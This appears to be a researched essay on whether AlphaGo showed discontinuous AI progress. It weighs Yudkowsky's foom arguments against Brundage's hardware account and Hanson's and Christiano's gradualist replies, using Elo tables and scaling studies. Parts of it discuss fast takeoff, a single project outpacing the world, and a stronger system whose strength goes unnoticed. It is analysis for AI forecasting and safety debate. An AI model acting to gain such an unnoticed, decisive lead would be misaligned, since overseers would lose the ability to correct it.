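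The 4–1 score fits the tweet but is weak evidence for the premise, because it hardly distinguishes an AlphaGo equal to Lee from a much stronger one. AlphaGo would have won 4–1 about 16 percent of the time if the two had been exactly equal, and about 20 percent of the time if it had been strong enough to win 95 percent of games. DeepMind also did not publish weekly ratings that could show when AlphaGo was level with Lee, and any estimate of how long programs spent in the human range depends on where one thinks that range begins.

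The premise also doesn't establish a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. It concerns how long AI takes to go from below human ability to above it, and a program could do that quickly by following a steep but regular trend. A fast transition would still matter to anyone hoping to study AI at about human level before having to deal with something stronger.

### Hidden strength and the fourth game

Yudkowsky's March essay is mostly about why observers might fail to see how strong a program is. He wrote it after AlphaGo's second win and posted it during the third game. Strong professionals thought the first two games were close and had shifted in AlphaGo's favor only late on. He suspected they had misread the board. Because AlphaGo's play didn't take its margin of victory into account, Lee's chances could have been falling steadily while the position still looked even. For all anyone could tell,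 he wrote, AlphaGo might have won even after giving Lee a one-stone handicap.

Yudkowsky compared human experts to people in the 11th century who see the plans for an air conditioner. They know about sweat, so they could appreciate running water through a house to cool it. But they would throw the plans away, because they don't know the relation between pressure and heat that makes an air conditioner work. Similarly, he argued, a Go professional might see AlphaGo's move and not understand why it was good. He expected the effect to be much larger outside Go, where people don't know all the rules.

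If that is right, people may underestimate a jump even after it has happened. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo illustrated how someone competing with a more capable system might not notice anything wrong until the end. He said AlphaGo was not hiding anything, since it had trained against copies of itself and probably had no model of human opponents.

Then Lee won the fourth game, which surprised Yudkowsky. In a note added at the top of his essay, he wrote that AlphaGo's loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He now thought the games might have looked close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search, not because AlphaGo's play was too deep for humans to follow. He also thought that what he called the "Kasparov Window" might be wider than he had assumed. This is the stage in which a machine is better than people in most respects but has flaws that a person can learn to exploit.

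In a second note, at the end, Yudkowsky qualified his concession by arguing that losing one game did not mean AlphaGo was only slightly better than Lee. He thought it was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many moves that merely looked stupid and a few that really were. He added that chess programs had passed the buggy stage years earlier, and that anyone who thought they saw a mistake in such a program's play was almost certainly wrong.

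The claim that programs pass the human level quickly remains in the notes, but a wide Kasparov Window weakens it. If people can keep winning some games against a machine that outplays them in most positions, real competition lasts longer than a comparison of average strength suggests.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 Yudkowsky noted that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was talking about training a version of AlphaGo without any human games. When DeepMind published that version in October 2017, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate.

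Hanson saw accumulated knowledge as the obstacle to very fast gains. Go players had built up plenty of it over centuries, including tactics and standard opening sequences for the corners, called joseki, and experts had taught these to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero started with none of this knowledge and became stronger than the versions that had learned from people. In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky recalls his earlier view that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", which he thought the result had confirmed.

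In Hanson's terms, the argument is about architecture and content, so it bears on one project's lead as well as on speed. If a good design can replace centuries of content in three days, a laboratory with the best design doesn't need the rest of the industry. Zero produced its own content, however, by playing 4.9 million games in those three days. A professional who played a thousand games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many. Silver and Hassabis, announcing the program, likewise described it as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Only the three days matter to a government or a rival company. As evidence about design, though, the result depends on the fact that a program can practise Go almost without limit and learn for certain who won each game.

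Yudkowsky anticipated the objection. Humans had the same closed game with the same simple rules, he replied, and still took centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone who wanted to keep accumulated knowledge as a barrier now had to make a more specific claim: that the wider world contains many facts which even a very fast AI could learn only slowly, and that it could not quickly absorb them from people either, although people learn them from each other. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world would end if it were false, and proposed writing it down and watching for evidence against it. The disagreement then comes down to whether thinking or experience is the bottleneck outside games. Fast thinking does not make a year-long medical trial finish sooner, but a better thinker may need fewer trials. AlphaGo Zero cannot settle that, since it could play out its experiments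 in a fraction of a second. (Hanson's own reply was that Go is too narrow a task to tell us much.)

The last argument is that capability can jump even without self-improvement. Most of Yudkowsky's case in 2008 relied on an AI that improves its own design. No version of AlphaGo did this, yet in about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional in an even game to being so strong that DeepMind stopped competing. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". If human engineers could produce gains that fast by improving and simplifying a design, an AI that could also improve its own design should progress even faster.

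That conclusion assumes that general AI is about as easy to improve as a Go program. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo lacked whatever makes humans general. But he argued that if progress were going to be slow, specialised and dependent on a large market even for general AI, he would expect this to be at least as true for AI without that generality, and it was not true for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero had a feedback loop in which search improved the network and the improved network improved the search. But the loop did not change the program's design, and its returns diminished. The 40-day run lasted about thirteen times as long as the three-day run and used a deeper network, but it finished only 877 Elo points higher.

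Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost a bet about how fast it improved, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He meant this as a further point against Hanson, and it can be one even though neither man expected the result. If Yudkowsky's view had given AlphaGo's rise a 10 percent chance and Hanson's had given it 2 percent, the result would favour Yudkowsky's view by five to one. But a third view might have done better than both. Someone who thought Go was an easy target for a large company with good neural networks might have given it 30 percent without believing anything in particular about foom, and Yudkowsky's advantage over Hanson is not evidence against that person's view.

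### Small innovations and large jumps

In a written debate in 2021, Yudkowsky answered a more moderate opponent, Christiano, who argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one with effects nearly as large. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on Issawiki, quotes Yudkowsky's reply. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability. Very little of what AlphaGo relied on was new, he argued, if one counts everything down to matrix multiplication and standard network components, yet it still broke the trend in Go. Many earlier technologies led up to it, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength.

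A technology can develop gradually without its capabilities growing gradually. DeepMind's experiments in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* offer a partial test, because they included versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. The full program won at least 95 percent of its games against these versions, which corresponds to a gap of over 500 Elo points. DeepMind estimated that one amateur dan is worth about 230 points, so removing a single component could lower AlphaGo's strength by more than two grades. This supports Yudkowsky. But the version with the value network and no rollouts still beat every earlier program, so AlphaGo did not need all its parts to surpass its rivals.

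However, the variants were cut-down copies of a finished program, so they do not show what DeepMind had built a year earlier. Two questions raised on Issawiki are how many designs DeepMind tried before this one and how good the second-best was. If DeepMind tried many, its programs may have improved fairly steadily in private, while the public saw only a jump.

At least one earlier result is public. In 2015, four people who later worked on AlphaGo published a network that won 11 percent of its games against the program Pachi without using search. AlphaGo's self-play network, also without search, won 85 percent. The difference is about 660 Elo points, a large gain for one research group in so short a time, but nobody outside DeepMind knows how many smaller steps it took. Researchers inside a company could use intermediate results to see what was coming, but a competitor or regulator who saw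 only the published programs would see a jump however many steps there were.

Yudkowsky did not think that heavy investment in AI would rule out such jumps. He pointed out in 2021 that companies were already spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but that no other team of similar size and computing power was trying to build a Go program like it. A field can be crowded even if almost nobody is working on the approach that turns out to matter. Whether AlphaGo is a guide to general AI therefore depends partly on whether the approach that leads to general AI will be equally neglected.

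## The case that hardware, data and effort explain the result

Just before the match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo was a smaller leap than it looked. He agreed that the program was impressive and much stronger than its rivals, but DeepMind had also put far more resources into it than anyone had put into a Go program before. He argued that people who compare AlphaGo with other programs without allowing for this may overestimate how much the methods had improved.

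### Adjusting for what DeepMind put in

Brundage argues that a milestone is evidence of progress in AI methods only after we adjust for hardware, data and effort. If a company runs someone else's Go program on a thousand processors, the record may jump even though nobody has learned anything new about how to play Go. Brundage wanted to track separate records, such as the best result by a small team with a small computer and the best by a large team with a huge one. On this view, Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines belong in different records.

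Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, based on a remark by David Silver and the number of authors on the *Nature* paper. Facebook had one or two people working on Go. AlphaGo was closer in scale to Deep Blue or Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, than to any earlier Go project. Silver and Aja Huang were also experts in computer Go before they started. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its Atari program to Go unchanged and got the same result. That would have been very hard. Hernandez and Brown (2020) guessed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that a scaled-up Atari program could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computing power to reach AlphaGo's level.

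Nobody knows how many Elo points a team of 20 adds, so adjusting for effort is a matter of judgment. Brundage thought the adjustment should slightly lower our opinion of the milestone.

He was less certain about data. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games, but he had not yet looked closely at what its rivals had learned from. He thought we might not know how much the human games mattered until DeepMind trained a version without them. AlphaGo Zero later became stronger without any. AlphaGo also trained on 30 million games it played against itself. DeepMind produced these by running its processors for longer, so that part of AlphaGo's data advantage was a hardware advantage.

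### The hardware test

Hardware is the easiest of these inputs to adjust for, because DeepMind measured its effect. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* describes a test in which DeepMind gave AlphaGo two seconds a move and varied the number of processors.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
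| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 47 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 142 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 61 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 28 |

Brundage pointed out that the smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, which DeepMind rated at 1,929 and 1,888. DeepMind's main comparison with those programs used the 8-GPU version, which made the lead look much larger. Hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage concluded that, on equal hardware, AlphaGo probably improved somewhat on earlier programs, but much less than DeepMind's main comparison suggested.

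The one-GPU version was 252 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win about four games in five. That gap is a little more than one amateur dan, so "slightly" is fair. But the conclusion depends heavily on the one-GPU row. The second GPU added 557 points, more than half the gain in the whole table, and put AlphaGo 809 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win 99 games in 100.

The first row is probably so low because AlphaGo's 40 parallel search threads all had to wait for a single GPU to evaluate both neural networks. A version with the opposite imbalance, eight GPUs but only one search thread, did about as badly, at 2,203. A program designed for one GPU might have done considerably better, so the row is weak evidence about what AlphaGo's methods could do on modest hardware.

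A smaller problem with the ratings supports Brundage's argument. The 8-GPU version is rated 2,890 both in this table and in the main tournament, where it had five seconds a move. The extra time should have made it stronger, so DeepMind probably used the same rating in both lists to connect them. If so, the ratings in the table are somewhat too high compared with Crazy Stone's.

It is also unclear what equal hardware would mean. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8, and neither used GPUs. DeepMind had given each program the best hardware it supported, so adding a GPU would not have helped Crazy Stone. AlphaGo could benefit from GPUs because it used neural networks, which would have been too slow in play without them. The gain depended on both the networks and the GPUs, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

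### Facebook's program and Zen

Brundage noted that DeepMind's comparison left out the newest programs. The best version of Facebook's darkforest had reached 5 dan on the KGS server, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it had started using neural networks. Deep learning was therefore already improving Go programs quickly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

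Brundage thought this reduced AlphaGo's lead slightly without eliminating it, and the ratings support his view. The older versions of Zen and Crazy Stone were both 6 dan, so at about 230 points a grade, a 7 dan program should rate around 2,150. That is close to the rating of AlphaGo on one GPU, but about 1,000 points below the version that beat Fan Hui.

The hardware explanation does not easily account for Facebook's program. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, though only 8 CPUs. It was still a grade below Crazy Stone, which single-machine AlphaGo beat almost every time. Facebook may have earned the 5 dan grade with fewer chips, and Brundage thought the fairest test would be to compare the two programs on the same hardware. Nobody could do that at the time, because the programs used different mixtures of chips and Facebook had taken its program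 offline.

### The projection to Lee Sedol's level

Brundage also used DeepMind's test to plot AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs. He then extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, closer to the conditions of the Seoul match. This gave a forecast rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. AlphaGo gained 278 points when it went from 8 to 280 GPUs, or about 180 points for each tenfold increase in chips. Raising the thinking time from two seconds to five minutes increases computation 150-fold. At the same rate, that would add about 390 points and bring the largest version to about 3,560. Brundage warned that the returns might diminish at higher levels of skill.

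Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won. But the result does not show that extra thinking time was the reason, because DeepMind had also improved the program, as he had expected.

### Gains on the same machine

DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo versions with parts removed are the best evidence against the view that hardware alone explains the result. Every version ran on one machine with 48 CPUs and had five seconds per move.

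| Version | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 8 | 2,890 |
| No value network | 8 | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 8 | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 8 | 2,077 |
| No neural networks | 0 | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 0 | 1,517 |

On the same eight GPUs, the value network added 474 points and the policy network added 813, so better hardware cannot explain either gain. With neither network, AlphaGo was more than 450 points weaker than Crazy Stone even though it had more CPUs. DeepMind's ordinary search was therefore not unusually strong, and AlphaGo's advantage over Crazy Stone came from the networks and the chips that ran them.

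Brundage overstated the networks' strength when he wrote that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search. AlphaGo did surpass them without rollouts, but that version still used tree search. Without search, the policy network rated above Pachi but well below Crazy Stone.

### Computing power in play and in training

Brundage's comparison was about the computers AlphaGo used during games. DeepMind also needed computers to train the networks beforehand, and a developer can use a lot of computing power for training and little for play, or the reverse.

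AlphaGo Zero played on only 4 TPUs. If hardware explains its strength, it has to be the hardware DeepMind used for training.

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for 29 days, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. Generating the 30 million self-play games probably took about as long again, which makes roughly 2,600 GPU-days in all. Under OpenAI's usual assumptions about how fast GPUs of the period were and how much of their capacity researchers used, that comes to between 4 and 9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computing as training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That comes to about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. These estimates are rough, but they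 suggest that Zero's training used a few hundred times as much computing as the first AlphaGo's.

An experiment with the board game Hex suggests that training can replace computation during games at a fairly steady rate. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method, which is closely related to AlphaGo Zero's, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during games. At that rate, a program with a hundred times as much training would need about 1/225 of the computation. The rate may be different for Go, but AlphaGo Zero's modest hardware during games is what one would expect after such a large increase in training.

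AlphaGo Zero is therefore weaker evidence against Brundage's view than it first appears. Its strength did not come from a large cluster running during matches, but DeepMind had already done much of the computation on many chips. The network redesign described earlier is still an improvement in method, because DeepMind compared the old and new networks on the same games.

### Later measurements of computing power and methods

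Jones's experiment also shows the effect of increasing computing power while keeping the method fixed. In the range where more training still helped, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training won about two games in three. Jones had wondered whether strength would rise in spikes, which might have meant that a network had suddenly discovered a key idea. He found none, though he cautioned that this could be a peculiarity of Hex and its simple rules.

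*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a similar relationship holds in Connect Four and Pentago, and that developers can use such regularities to plan how much computing power they need for a given strength. DeepMind may not have used its own computing power efficiently. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) says that if the pattern from those two games also applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero would have ended up stronger after the same amount of training with a network up to 100 times larger. However, a larger network plays more slowly, which is a disadvantage in timed games.

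The history of computer Go is less regular. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the strength of Go programs since 1990 with the computing power they used. On average, programs with ten times as much computing power were rated 246 Elo points higher, almost the same as the 242 points found in chess. But computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation in strength among Go programs, compared with 88 percent in chess. Go programs were typically about 400 points stronger or weaker than predicted from their hardware, so methods must have mattered a great deal. The 246-point average probably also includes some of the effect of better methods, because newer programs tended to have both better methods and bigger computers.

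Other studies have measured progress in methods directly, by comparing how much computation newer and older programs need to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown calculated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level about a year later with an eighth of the training computation. In image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 over seven years.

David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, went much further with his program KataGo. He compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which took about 74 GPU-years to train. KataGo surpassed it after 1.4 GPU-years, spread over 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. To find out why, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer training took. Techniques that might work for other problems made training about 3.6 times faster, and those specific to Go another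 2.6 times, for a combined speedup of about ninefold. Wu thought this figure was too low because the test runs were short, and that differences in infrastructure probably explained some of the remaining gap between the two programs.

KataGo suggests that playing Go at this level doesn't require a huge team and a vast amount of hardware, since a single author, Wu, and a few dozen GPUs were enough by 2019. But Wu already knew that the approach worked and could build on DeepMind's published method. In a summary of Hernandez and Brown's study, OpenAI describes this as a common pattern, in which researchers first reach a new ability using a lot of computing power and then find ways to reach it with much less. They may also use the computing power they save to make the system stronger. By 2022, KataGo's networks had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat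 Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about thirty times as much as the version that overtook ELF.

### How much hardware leaves unexplained

The largest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's test was rated 1,239 points above Crazy Stone. If the one-GPU version is the right comparison, better methods account for 252 of those points, or about a fifth. If the two-GPU version is, they account for 809, or about two-thirds.

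A third estimate compares AlphaGo's hardware with Crazy Stone's. AlphaGo's largest version had 60 times as many CPUs. At the average rate found by Thompson and colleagues, that difference is worth about 440 points, which leaves 800 unexplained. Counting the GPUs would increase hardware's share. If they raised the total difference to a thousandfold, hardware would explain about 740 points and leave 500 unexplained.

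The lowest of these estimates depends on the badly balanced one-GPU machine, so a remainder of 500 to 800 points, roughly half of the gain, seems more reasonable. Some of that remainder still came from hardware, because Crazy Stone's simpler move predictions needed far less training than AlphaGo's, which took weeks on 50 GPUs.

A fair adjustment must also correct the earlier trend. In a 2013 study quoted by Hernandez and Brown, Katja Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware in several areas, including chess and Go. Algorithms would then account for a third to a half of earlier progress. If they also account for about half of AlphaGo's gain, correcting both figures leaves the jump about as large as before, or somewhat larger. If they account for only a fifth, the jump shrinks by roughly half. Brundage's adjustment therefore reduces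 the discontinuity only if AlphaGo relied more on hardware than its predecessors did, and the evidence for that is mostly the one-GPU rating.

### How spending can cause a jump

Even if hardware explained the entire gain, AlphaGo could still have been a real jump in performance, because spending on hardware can grow much faster than the technology improves. OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Computing power for these runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. If it had kept doubling every two years, as it had before 2012, it would have grown only about sixfold.

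Spending more brings a result forward in time. If the cost of reaching some level of performance falls by a factor f each year, a project that spends R times as much as its rivals gets there early by

years gained = log R ÷ log f

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the computation needed for a given result halves every 16 months, the rate OpenAI reports for image recognition. The cost of that result then falls by a factor of about 2.4 a year. A company that spends 100 times as much as everyone else gets the result about five years early, without better ideas. Someone who watches only the best program would see this as a sudden jump.

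Brundage accepted that new money, data and effort could push performance above the trend set by small projects, but he objected to treating the result as an equally large advance in methods. That distinction may matter less to a rival or a government than the performance itself, because a company that suddenly has a much stronger system can use it whether the gain came from better methods or more spending. The cause does affect who could have seen the jump coming, because large purchases are harder to hide than an idea.

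A jump that comes from spending is also hard to repeat. After a company raises its budget a hundredfold, it needs another hundredfold increase to produce another jump of the same size. Budgets still had room to grow that much in 2018. OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

Brundage's argument implies that jumps could be larger in other circumstances. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, with the same algorithms and much better hardware, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. That would have required other researchers not to pursue the method in the meantime, but by early 2016 Facebook and the developers of Zen were already adding neural networks to their programs.

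## The case that a jump in Go would not carry over to general AI

Even if AlphaGo was a real jump and better methods explain much of it, it may be a poor guide to general AI. Hanson argued that a Go program does one thing, whereas a general AI would have to do nearly everything. Christiano argued that hardly anyone was trying to build a strong Go program before DeepMind, whereas a great many people will be trying to build general AI. Issawiki points out that Hanson's argument holds even if Go strength jumped, while Christiano's may not.

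### Products and nations

Hanson answered Yudkowsky in 2016 by comparing firms with nations. A small team working in secret can sometimes improve a firm's product enormously with one idea. But such ideas are rare, and most of a product's value comes from many small improvements that people find through practice. A nation contains so many of these teams that one team's breakthrough hardly affects the total, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would badly harm itself. Nations therefore grow much more steadily than firms.

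Part of the case is that sudden jumps in individual products can average out across an economy. Consider an economy of 1,000 equally valuable products, each with a 5 percent chance every year of improving by 60 percent and otherwise staying the same. A single product may go twenty years without improving and then jump. The whole economy grows by 3 percent a year on average, and if the improvements are independent, its growth stays between about 2.2 and 3.8 percent in 19 years out of 20.

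Hanson thought software followed the same pattern. Broad software, such as an operating system, takes a much larger team to build than a single application and depends less on any one innovation. He defined human-level general AI as software with near-human ability at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, which makes its scope more like a nation's than a product's. On this view, AlphaGo was a software product that improved in a large jump, and such jumps are not especially unusual.

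A reader of Hanson's post pointed to another program, which had recently beaten the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. It had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and the rest were smaller. Progress can therefore come mostly in small steps even within one game. AlphaGo's progress came in larger steps, since the value network alone was worth 474 points in DeepMind's tests.

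However, the arithmetic assumes that the improvements are independent. If one innovation improves 300 of the 1,000 products by 60 percent in the same year, the whole economy gains 18 percent, or nearly six years' normal growth. Hanson agreed that the real dispute was whether innovations could be this general. For one project to outgrow the world, a small team that shares little would have to find innovations that apply far more broadly, and bring far larger gains at once, than any software has so far. Hanson did not rule this out, but thought the idea had received more attention than its importance warranted.

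### One more general tool

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's view, because a simple design had replaced centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. A sorting routine can put a million names in order, and linear regression finds patterns in data that nobody could see by eye. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable new tool, but all these tools together were still nowhere near general AI, and he saw no reason to think this was the last one needed.

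In Hanson's experience, people solve most problems by combining simple tools, and the combinations become so complicated that managing them is the main difficulty. When he said that architecture was not the key to general AI, he meant that it can matter a great deal within one simple tool but much less in a large system made from many. He also estimated that at past rates of progress human-level AI might take centuries, a forecast that language models have since made very hard to defend.

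Hanson disagreed with the view that, once people have enough good tools, a few obvious combinations might be enough for almost any task. On that view, the team that found the last tool could gain an enormous advantage. He accepted that neither this view nor his own could be "easily and clearly proven wrong".

One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than another item on the list. Earlier Go programs had combined many specialised parts, and DeepMind improved on them by removing some. Hanson answered that he was treating it as a step from N general tools to N + 1. The reader replied that tools differ in how much they can do, so counting them is not enough.

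DeepMind quickly extended AlphaGo Zero's method to other games, which it could not have done if the program's success had depended on some peculiarity of Go. In December 2017 it announced AlphaZero, which used almost the same method to learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. MuZero, which followed in 2019, also learned Atari games, and it learned how each game responded to its moves without being told.

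Only the training procedure carried over from Go to other games. A network trained on Go could not play chess, so DeepMind had to train a new one for each game. Each game also provided a clear score and unlimited practice, which few jobs in the economy do. Some of the complexity returned when other people tried to make the method more efficient. Wu made KataGo's training about nine times faster by adding a number of separate techniques, several of them specific to Go. This accumulation of techniques looks much more like Hanson's picture of steady improvement through practice.

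Readers also disagreed about what makes a system general. One said the brain may combine many specialised parts, much as a carpenter builds a wardrobe with a saw, a drill and a hammer rather than a single wardrobe-building tool. Another pointed out that evolution never selected people for chemistry or computer science, so these abilities must have come from a shared set of more basic ones. If AI developers found such a set, their systems might gain many abilities at about the same time. The two views are compatible, but the dispute is about how many parts the set needs and whether developers would see large benefits before they had all of them.

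### Evidence that could change Hanson's mind

In 2016 Hanson proposed settling the question by building a dataset of software projects and innovations, recording the scope, cost and value of each, the size of the team, and how much it shared with others. If innovations in some part of AI turned out to be much more general and much lumpier than the rest, the data would support Yudkowsky. Researchers could then use the data to estimate how likely a small team was to end up with a large share of the world's AI capability.

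Such a dataset would be hard to build. The scope of an innovation often becomes clear only years later, as with the residual networks that DeepMind took from image recognition for AlphaGo Zero. The estimate would also depend most on the largest innovations, and the dataset would contain very few of them.

In the 2017 discussion, Hanson thought the best evidence about whether broad systems need complexity was how complex the existing ones are, including the human brain. A reader said either of two findings would move him towards Yudkowsky's view: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. Large language models look like evidence against Hanson's view because they do a very wide range of tasks with one fairly uniform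 network, though the companies that train them employ thousands of people.

Hanson could be wrong about complexity and still be right that no project would get far ahead. A design simple enough to explain in one paper is also easy to copy. Facebook reproduced AlphaZero, and Wu surpassed Facebook's version with a few dozen GPUs. If general AI needs only a simple design, the leading team's advantage will depend on how well it keeps that design secret and on whether rivals have the hardware to use it.

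### Christiano's argument from neglected fields

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse general AI first, which would already transform the world. He forecast that world output would double within a four-year period before it doubled within a one-year period. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes, output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of a little under 3 percent a year, while doubling in four years would take about 19 percent. At about the same time, in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace collected arguments for a sudden jump. She did not find them compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many thoughtful people expected one project to get far ahead of the others.

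AlphaGo looks like a counterexample to gradual progress because no slightly worse program came before it. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that Go had improved so quickly because people had previously invested so little in it. One programmer, for example, had written most of Zen, an earlier Go program. Christiano used the phrase "pull an AlphaGo" to describe a large laboratory taking over a record that an individual programmer had held. He accepted that the result was a jump, and his best guess was that DeepMind's eventual lead was about ten years.

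Christiano argued that when few people work on something, many easy improvements remain. A newcomer with twenty times the staff can make many of them at once, and the public sees the combined effect. As the technology becomes valuable, more people join and use up the easy improvements. Those that remain are smaller, and there are enough of them to average out. A newcomer also can't easily outspend everyone else twentyfold, because the leaders are already spending as much as they can afford. Christiano described this as the difference between an innovation and an industry. He expected general AI to be an industry with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars behind it long before it could take over the world.

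A new approach could still replace the standard one. Christiano thought that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones but improve faster. Investors ignore them in small fields, but in valuable fields they fund them well before they overtake the old ones. An observer can then plot the performance of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. The main exception is a company that puts, say, 20 person-years into a secret project.

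The argument rests on two generalisations that Christiano said were only typically true: giant leaps are rare where many people have been making slow, steady progress, and many people will be trying where there is a lot of money to be made. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment itself jumped, for example if the world spent $1 trillion on AI research in one year after spending $100 billion in all of history before it. He put the probability of the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky expected at 10 to 20 percent.

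### Computer chess as a comparison

Chess is a natural comparison for Christiano's argument, because it resembles Go but had attracted more programmers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating for the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The association tests programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware. The ratings never jumped ahead of a linear trend by as much as ten years of progress.

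The most notable exception to the steady trend was a modest jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. It came partly from a new program, Deep Rybka 3, and partly from the association's move of some programs to a faster computer at about the same time. Other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded a large gain for Rybka, but a smaller one than the Swedish association's list did.

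These ratings cover only programs on standard hardware, so they leave out Deep Blue, which used custom chips, and AlphaZero, which used Google's TPUs. Those are the two events in chess that most resemble AlphaGo. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph including them would rise a little faster at each, though he said he had no strong opinion. Christiano did not know how much neural networks had changed the trend, because the latest rating he had seen was for an early version. The Swedish list is good evidence that ordinary chess programs improved smoothly, but weak evidence about what happens when a large company suddenly takes an interest.

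Chess and Go also differ in ways unrelated to the number of people working on them. Chess programmers could keep making small changes to an evaluation function that already worked, while Go programs improved greatly each time someone found a substitute for one, first tree search and then the value network. Go might therefore have jumped even if as many people had worked on it as on chess. If this explanation is right, the chance of a similar jump in general AI depends on whether it still lacks some essential part, which we can't learn from the number of researchers.

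### AI Impacts' survey of technologies

Two games are a very small sample. In a broader survey, AI Impacts (2015) looked for jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, from the span of bridges to the energy of particle accelerators. It found ten events that clearly put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. Twenty of the measures had at least one jump of ten years or more.

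AI Impacts regards its figures as a loose upper limit on how often similar technologies jump, because it chose technologies that it thought might have jumped and invited suggestions from the public. It also warns that the data probably contain many minor errors.

The results differ by what the measures describe:

| Type of measure | Measures | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
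|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Proxy for a product's performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is roughly what Hanson and Christiano would expect, because a single feature can jump while a product as a whole improves more steadily. But AI Impacts chose only six performance measures, and the difference could easily be due to which ones it happened to choose.

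The most relevant case may be AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of trend. Image recognition already had an annual competition and many research groups, so the result fits Christiano's argument. But this evidence is limited, because the trend before AlexNet covered only two years of competition results.

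### The Wright Flyer and nuclear weapons

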